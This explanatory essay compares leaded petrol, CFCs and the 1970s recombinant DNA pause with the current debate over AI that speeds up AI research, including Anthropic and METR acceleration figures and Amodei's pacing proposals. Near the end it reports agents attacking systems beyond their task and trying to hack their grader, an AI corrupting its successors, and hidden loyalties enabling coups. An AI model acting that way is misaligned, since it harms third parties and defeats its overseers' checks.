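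The dilemma gets worse when a technology spreads faster, because some harms take just as long to appear however quickly people adopt it. Lung cancer from asbestos, for instance, typically develops twenty years or more after a worker first breathes the dust. Suppose a product has 1,000 users and causes a disease that doctors can recognise only after ten years. If the number of users doubles every five years, 4,000 people will be using the product when doctors identify the disease. If it doubles every year, about a million will be, and there will be far more factories making the product and far more workers and investors with a reason to defend it. Better monitoring can shorten the wait only if the disease has signs that can be detected earlier.

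Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, and keeping alternatives available. A country that sold both alcohol blends and leaded petrol could have dropped the lead more easily. Collingridge also preferred small, gradual steps, but Genus and Stirling note that some problems, such as climate change, seem to require large and urgent ones.

### Unused time and necessary time

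Leaded petrol shows that slow change can be dangerous, but few people who fear rapid change deny this. They can reply that safety requires time, but that time alone does not guarantee it. They can also point out that the decisive step with lead was hasty. The additive went from the laboratory to the pump in about two years, and the only independent study before it became widespread took seven months. This reply is only partly convincing, because the committee asked for more research and the government then had decades to fund it.

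Children breathed more lead with each decade of delay because people were driving more. If traffic had grown half as fast, leaded petrol would have done less harm by the time the EPA acted, even if officials had wasted just as many years.

The response to CFCs took most of the time available. Eleven years passed between the hypothesis and the discovery of the ozone hole, two more before the treaty, and another nine before rich countries stopped production. If production had kept doubling every six years after 1974, it would have reached about 4.5 times its 1974 level by 1987. Consumers and the early bans prevented that growth, so the negotiators had a much smaller problem to solve.

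The ozone layer also fared better because CFCs contain chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone dozens of times more effectively, atom for atom. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland in 1995, said in his prize lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s. Scientists would then have had to discover the cause and find substitutes after the damage had spread worldwide.

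## Recombinant DNA and the research pause of 1974 to 1976

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments, although none had yet harmed anyone. They wanted rules for the technique while only a few laboratories could use it. By contrast, lead additives and CFCs had been on sale for decades before governments restricted them.

### The experiment that Berg gave up

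Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes the usual method. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. An enzyme cuts the plasmids open and cuts up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. When scientists mix the two, some plasmids close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. Bacteria take up these plasmids and copy them each time they divide. Less than a thousandth of such a bacterium's DNA comes from the frog.

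The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object because he feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer-causing genes through the population. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. An escape was plausible. Many researchers still sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth, and when Berg later had his staff's blood tested, all of them had antibodies to SV40, although nobody reported an illness.

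The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis showed that one enzyme left "sticky" ends on any DNA it cut, so pieces from different species joined readily. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) got bacteria to copy spliced plasmids, and then, with Berg's student John Morrow, frog genes. Other laboratories began asking for the plasmids. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that Berg was shocked that some wanted them for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up in his own laboratory.

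### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also urged caution with other animal DNA, but asked for no limits on the rest of the field. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and called for an international meeting early the next year.

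The letter came three years after Pollack's telephone call and thirteen months after Boyer announced the first results at a conference. By the time the researchers agreed to wait, the technique had gone from a plan to a working method.

About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They decided that most of the research should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

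| Risk level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, inward air flow, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
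| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, and thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The participants agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to attempt yet, even at the highest level of containment. These included copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

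The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, ranging from an ordinary hospital laboratory to one where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. A second scale, EK1 to EK3, graded the bacteria. For the upper levels of this scale, scientists altered *E. coli* so that it needed nutrients scarce in nature and died in sunlight or bile.

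The EK2 level required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to pass on the foreign DNA outside the laboratory's special conditions. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so spilling one millilitre would release about ten such cells. Spilling ten litres would release about 100,000, which helps explain the limit on volume.

### What the time bought

Very little evidence about the danger emerged in the seven months between the letter and the meeting. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, asked how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk" (quoted in Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The main achievement of the pause was a way to take that risk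 in small steps, starting with weakened bacteria in closed laboratories.

Most of the knowledge came after work resumed. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* in general use, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. After decades in the laboratory, the strain could no longer colonize a normal human gut. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, now called introns, which bacteria cannot edit out, so bacteria were unlikely to make working proteins from natural animal genes. NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. By 1983 it had exempted many kinds of experiment completely.

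The absence of accidents alone would have been a poor reason to relax. If 3,000 experiments cause no accident, the true risk could still be as high as one in 1,000 per experiment, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the next million experiments would cause about 1,000 accidents. Cancers can also take decades to appear, so a few years without known harm were little evidence that the tumour viruses that had started the alarm were safe to work with.

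The Falmouth specialists had a better reason, because they could explain why an escaped K-12 bacterium would do no harm. NIH scientists later tested the fear directly by putting the whole genome of a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli*. Mice that ate or were injected with the live bacteria did not become infected. But the team published this experiment, the most relevant one, in 1979, after NIH had relied on expert judgement for the first big relaxation. That judgement also covered only one laboratory strain, not the splicing of genes into dangerous germs.

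Laboratories did make mistakes. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how a technician at the company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1982. The company's president then took water samples from nearby sewers. By that time, safety depended much more on the bacteria being harmless than on keeping them inside the laboratory.

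### Why researchers kept to the pause

Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists everywhere observed the pause, although many disliked it. Both had helped organise the Asilomar conference, and no inspector checked compliance, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account.

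Conditions for a pause were unusually favourable. Few laboratories had the skills and materials, and many of the leading researchers knew one another. Most depended on public money. NIH was a major funder of American molecular biology and also supported some European laboratories, while the Medical Research Council paid for much of the British work. A scientist who ignored the letter would have risked their funding and their reputation. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, add that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the ocean. The request was also modest. It covered two kinds of experiment, and a meeting was planned within months, so a laboratory could work on something else in the meantime. People who want to slow AI often cite Asilomar as a precedent, but these conditions are a reason to be careful with the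 comparison.

Money was already becoming more important. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause that both men had endorsed. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and several groups were soon racing to copy the insulin gene. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team kept working with the resulting bacteria for weeks after learning of the breach, and eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

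Genentech found a legal way around the strictest requirements. Work with natural human DNA required a P4 laboratory, because an unknown fragment might contain a hidden virus. The company hired chemists to synthesize an insulin gene, so its contents were known. This was arguably a success for the rules, since it avoided the hazard they were meant to prevent. But NIH could impose its rules only on institutions it funded. In 1977, members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have extended the rules to private companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

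### Who chose the questions

The scientists who called the pause also decided what to discuss at the 1975 meeting. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and the use of gene splicing in weapons from discussion. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and control over research, but left him out. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that the public should take part in the decisions.

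Berg and Singer reply that the agenda was deliberately narrow because the meeting was short, the danger to health seemed more urgent, and human applications were still speculative. That is a fair defence of leaving out human genetic engineering. It is a weaker defence of leaving out weapons, because the secret Soviet biological weapons programme later used genetic engineering, and better laboratory safety could not protect anyone from a government that wanted dangerous germs. The public did not know what to ask about commerce, since Berg knew of Stanford's patent application before the meeting but few other participants did.

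The public soon got a say in Cambridge, where Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university for years, called hearings in June and July 1976. In MIT's film *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know the abbreviations. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months and later extended the halt.

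The council also set up a citizens' review board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager explained that he had decided against appointing a mixture of supporters and opponents. The members he chose included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. According to Talbot, none of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 they recommended letting the research continue under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards. The council made these recommendations law in February. It also banned P4 work and created a city committee to oversee the universities.

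The board's verdict is a partial answer to the control critique. Its members had no careers at stake, yet they reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, which suggests that self-interest had not badly distorted the scientists' judgement about safety. But the board also set aside the "philosophical issues" as outside its task, so nobody with authority considered the questions that Baltimore had excluded.

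Baltimore complained that Cambridge now forbade experiments that NIH allowed, and told MIT, "We need to be cloning now." But the rules did not drive the industry away. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge to neighbouring towns because the argument there was already over. The company helped the city revive its rules, which the council had repealed by accident. Scheffler argues that firms valued settled regulation more than lenient regulation. The area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, though being near Harvard and MIT mattered at least as much as the rules.

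### Prudence or lost time

Most biologists now think the original fear was mistaken. Berg and Singer counted millions of experiments by 1995 with no documented harm to public health. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon turned against the restrictions. According to Distillations, when a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

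The case against the pause is a version of the exposure argument. At a safety meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would slow cancer research. He said the research might save enough lives to justify it even if five or ten people died. No treatment was nearly ready in 1974, however, so his reasoning is weaker here than it would be for a delay to high-yield wheat. Genentech's partnership did not produce human insulin in bacteria until 1978, and diabetics already had insulin from animals. Berg and Singer recall that useful products took longer than expected because the experiments were difficult. Researchers on tumour viruses probably lost the most time, since they faced some of the strictest rules for years after Asilomar.

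A decision can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small. Suppose an epidemic from an escaped microbe would have done 10,000 times as much harm as the delay. The pause was then worthwhile if it removed more than a one in 10,000 chance of that epidemic, and nobody in 1974 could show that the chance was lower. This reasoning has a weakness, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any new technology. But in this case Pollack had described a specific way the research could cause harm, and the delay did little harm and was easy to reverse.

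The case is some evidence that people in a fast-moving field can slow part of it down before an accident forces them to. The outcome is weaker evidence about whether going faster would have been dangerous, since researchers using a harmless strain of *E. coli* could probably have skipped the pause without harm.

### The fiftieth anniversary and mirror bacteria

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the process a "remarkable success story" while accepting that the fears were greatly overstated. They value the precedent of scientists limiting their own work and revising the limits as they learned more. But Yi finds little evidence that the rules effectively controlled the commercial races that followed. In February 2025, the anniversary year, scientists returned to Asilomar to discuss newer dangers.

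One of these is mirror life. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists warned of the danger to living things. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" nobody should create it.

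Biologists have more time than they had in 1974. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years. But learning about the danger through cautious experiments is less attractive than it was then, because a single escape might be impossible to reverse. Deciding where research should stop is also hard, since individual mirror molecules are not alive and could make useful medicines. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes scientists pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. An agreement never to build mirror bacteria would have to bind future scientists who are still at school, while the Berg letter only asked researchers to wait for a meeting early the next year.

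## AI systems that help to build better AI systems

Biologists in the 1970s had to plan every gene-splicing experiment themselves, so their field could advance only as fast as they could work. AI systems, by contrast, can help design, train and test their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, whether AI does a small part of the work or all of it.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of how AI systems could build better AI systems in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence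 far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Writers who quote this passage often leave out the condition, as Gizmodo points out. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. His claim is a form of the exposure argument, and it is in tension with the condition, because building the machine early leaves less time to make sure it is docile.

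Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. According to You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*, he later came to expect extinction where he had once written of survival.

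His argument gives a reason to think improvement could continue, but it does not establish how fast. A machine cleverer than any person might still need ten years to design a successor that was 1% better. Whether the process explodes depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next one.

### The mathematics of the feedback loop

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with an equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback:

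d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the ability of AI systems, *k* is a constant, and *r* measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. When *A* doubles, progress becomes 2^*r* times as fast, and the next doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the last. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Length of the first four doublings (months) | Long-run growth |
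|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Infinite after about 41 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Infinite after 24 months |

Above *r* = 1 the growth is hyperbolic, and *r* = 2 gives the equation that von Foerster's group used for population.

Several recent models take *A* to be the efficiency of AI software. If AI systems do the research, doubling that efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and the easiest discoveries come first. In these models *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, where doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^*λ*, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and growth explodes. If *λ* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.6, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling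 of *A* takes longer than the last. A small error in measuring either value could therefore reverse the forecast.

Ord shows that this equation leaves out an important possibility, that progress is proportional to *A* log *A* instead of a power of *A*. The percentage growth rate then keeps rising, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential, but it rises too slowly for *A* to reach infinity at any date. With natural logarithms and a starting value of 2, *A* is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

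Growth of this kind becomes the normal case once the model includes what Ord calls the generation time, the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop. If each generation of AI takes six months to build the next, only ten generations fit into five years. Each generation adds a finite amount of ability, so the total stays finite however large the improvements become.

For ability to become infinite in a limited period, the generations of AI systems must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that period. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do, because they add up to two years. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shorten too slowly, because they have no finite total. If generations shorten fast enough, ability becomes infinite even when each one adds only the same small amount.

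Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, AI systems work on speeding up the computers they run on, so each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, only five doublings fit into the four years, and computers become 32 times faster. After that, they still become 16 times faster every year.

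Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but improving how developers train models takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips can take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would first accelerate as AI took over the research, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off. Nobody could identify an explosion from a few months of rising growth rates, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of the process. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

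Ord points out that AI would bring many of the same risks as infinite growth even if it only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace, so a government that took two years to respond to a problem would face twenty years of progress in the meantime.

### How speed could do harm

One danger is that research on what AI can do will accelerate more than research on making it safe. A program can check whether new code runs faster, but no simple test shows whether a model is honest. If AI made capability research ten times faster and safety research three times faster, a safety problem that used to take three years to solve would take one. In that year, however, capabilities would advance by what used to be ten years' progress, rather than the three years' progress that used to occur while the problem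 was being solved. Ord adds that a single AI system with harmful aims could deliberately corrupt the successors it helped to build.

Speed can also remove warning signs. If a company releases a new model every three months and research becomes ten times faster, each release contains two and a half years of progress at the old pace. People may never use the moderately capable systems whose failures would have revealed a problem while it was small. Developers could reduce this danger by testing more intermediate versions, but they would have to wait long enough to learn from the results.

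Faster progress also makes a lead over competitors more valuable. If AI ability doubles every year, a company that is six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes its systems 64 times as capable.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what a small group might do with such a lead. People who try to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. The paper warns that leaders could openly build AI systems loyal only to themselves, or that developers could hide such loyalties in systems that a government or army later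 adopts. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that was very good at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

Only exclusive access depends directly on the speed of invention. A president could make an army of machines personally loyal over twenty years as well as over two, although slower change would give courts and legislators more opportunity to object. The safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors recommend, such as independent audits for hidden loyalties and rules against letting AI assist a coup, mainly concern control of AI. But they take time to set up, and a rapid intelligence explosion could give a company or government a decisive lead before the safeguards were in place.

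El Louadi (2025) takes the control argument further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, where he considers talk of an intelligence explosion a distraction from the power that a few companies already have over computing and personal data. This objection is a good one against anyone who ignores present harms, but the two concerns are compatible, since an intelligence explosion could give those companies more power.

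### How fast AI research is moving

El Louadi also wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement. Much more evidence appeared in the following year, though most of it came from companies describing their own work.

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published some internal figures in *When AI builds itself*. Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added in May, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the increase in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much work as they would have without AI, but the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculated that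 if the new code was as good as the old, coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

Claude was much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. On average, models made it about 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic also asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a wrong direction. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this doesn't show that the model had better judgement overall.

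According to Anthropic, the length of task that AI can reliably complete alone was doubling every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. If a response took two years, that length would grow 64-fold in the meantime at the faster rate, compared with 11-fold at the slower one.

In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The company's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed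 the threshold.

That review was part of a larger assessment, for which METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had probably been improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main estimate at a 1.9-fold speedup and the plausible range (at 95% confidence) between 1.5-fold and 2.8-fold. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the tests produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

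Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers must have become far more than twice as fast. Part of the improvement in AI comes from larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace would require better methods to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, output rises with the square root of their speed, so they must work four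 to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

Cotra sees the result as a sign that much faster progress may follow. But on her assumptions, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the overall pace, so a shortage of computing power already cancels most of the benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Still, a year of scores from one company is a short record to extrapolate from, and Ord's work shows that such a record can establish little about an explosion.

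Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, although AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved. In an interview in late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

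The two statements could both be true. If each advance is harder than the last, a laboratory needs more and more work to keep a steady pace, and AI could supply that work without raising the growth rate. Kavukcuoglu also used a broad definition, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both companies have commercial reasons to advertise rapid progress and regulatory reasons to play it down.

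Epoch AI, an independent research group, tested whether models could do its own work. It gave six models eleven tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could "not yet" automate its work (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026).

This result is consistent with a large acceleration at Anthropic. A company can move much faster if people choose the experiments and AI carries them out, and most progress in AI comes from many small improvements. But the result is also some evidence that AI cannot yet run the whole loop without people, although designing graphics and drafting articles differ from training models.

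### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the forecast from AI to technology in general. They think advanced AI will likely produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimated in 2025 that the work AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year. Each year, running a given model took about a tenth as much computing power, and companies had about 2.5 times as many chips.

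While AI systems did much less research than humans, growth in their effort would add little to the total. Once research effort by AI systems matched human effort, the total would rise about 13-fold in the following year and more than 300-fold in two years, if the trend continued. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits on electricity, chips and data to slow the growth eventually, but they think the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold first.

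Their forecast requires technology to advance only ten times as fast, which leaves ample room for wasted effort and slow experiments. It still goes far beyond the current evidence. METR measured a doubling in one company's progress on tasks with clear answers, and drug trials or new power stations may not speed up similarly.

### Faster defences and slower adoption

AI could speed up the response to danger as well as the danger itself. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, which gave defenders a chance to fix them before attackers found them. In another project, AI agents studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about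 $18,000. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

The software project also shows the limits of this reply. Anthropic says that the main delay in cyber defence has moved from finding flaws to repairing them. AI had sped up finding flaws far more than repairing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice to decision-makers now, so that they are already in use when change accelerates. They also want governments to remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using advanced AI. But some decisions, such as an agreement to share power, may be possible only before one side gains a large lead, and better advice would come too late for those.

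The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society will change so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and getting them adopted. Adoption takes time because organisations have to change how they work and, in fields such as medicine, must first establish that a system is safe. One widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

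Their main historical parallel is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first public power stations opened. They took about another twenty years to reach half. Factories had run all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts, and many owners at first replaced the engine with a large motor. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings. Owners waited to do this because it meant rebuilding factories that were still profitable. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the change.

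This is good evidence that a better technology may not transform an economy quickly, but it applies less well to AI research itself. AI companies can start using a new model on the day they finish it, without having to persuade hospitals to adopt it or rebuild factories around it. They still have to wait for chips, power and the results of experiments, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some abilities can improve only through use in the real world. Those limits may slow invention, but a company could still speed up its own research while other industries adopt AI slowly.

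Some dangers do not require wide adoption of AI. One group with a very capable model could attack the computer networks of hospitals and water companies around the world while these organisations were still deciding whether to buy AI defences. Slow adoption would protect many workers from the sudden loss of income that handloom weavers suffered, but it could leave these organisations more exposed to attack.

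## The dispute over slowing AI and who should decide its pace

In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies began asking for limits on how fast they develop AI. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause the most advanced AI development, and its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In September the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, wrote that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to back an international slowdown (Landemore and Tang, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). Some opponents think fast progress is safe or necessary. Others agree that it is dangerous but object to the companies setting the pace.

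### Amodei's plan

The most detailed proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gave two reasons for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

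Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares doing safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, so he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants more time for public debate. In the earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

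His plan has three steps:

1. Each company that builds the most advanced ("frontier") models gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government support because they raise legal problems.
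3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge within hours.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation. Eli Lifland, of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, quotes much of the detail in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026):

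1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
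5. Government and industry pace the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

He also wants the government to be able to block releases, training runs and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk.

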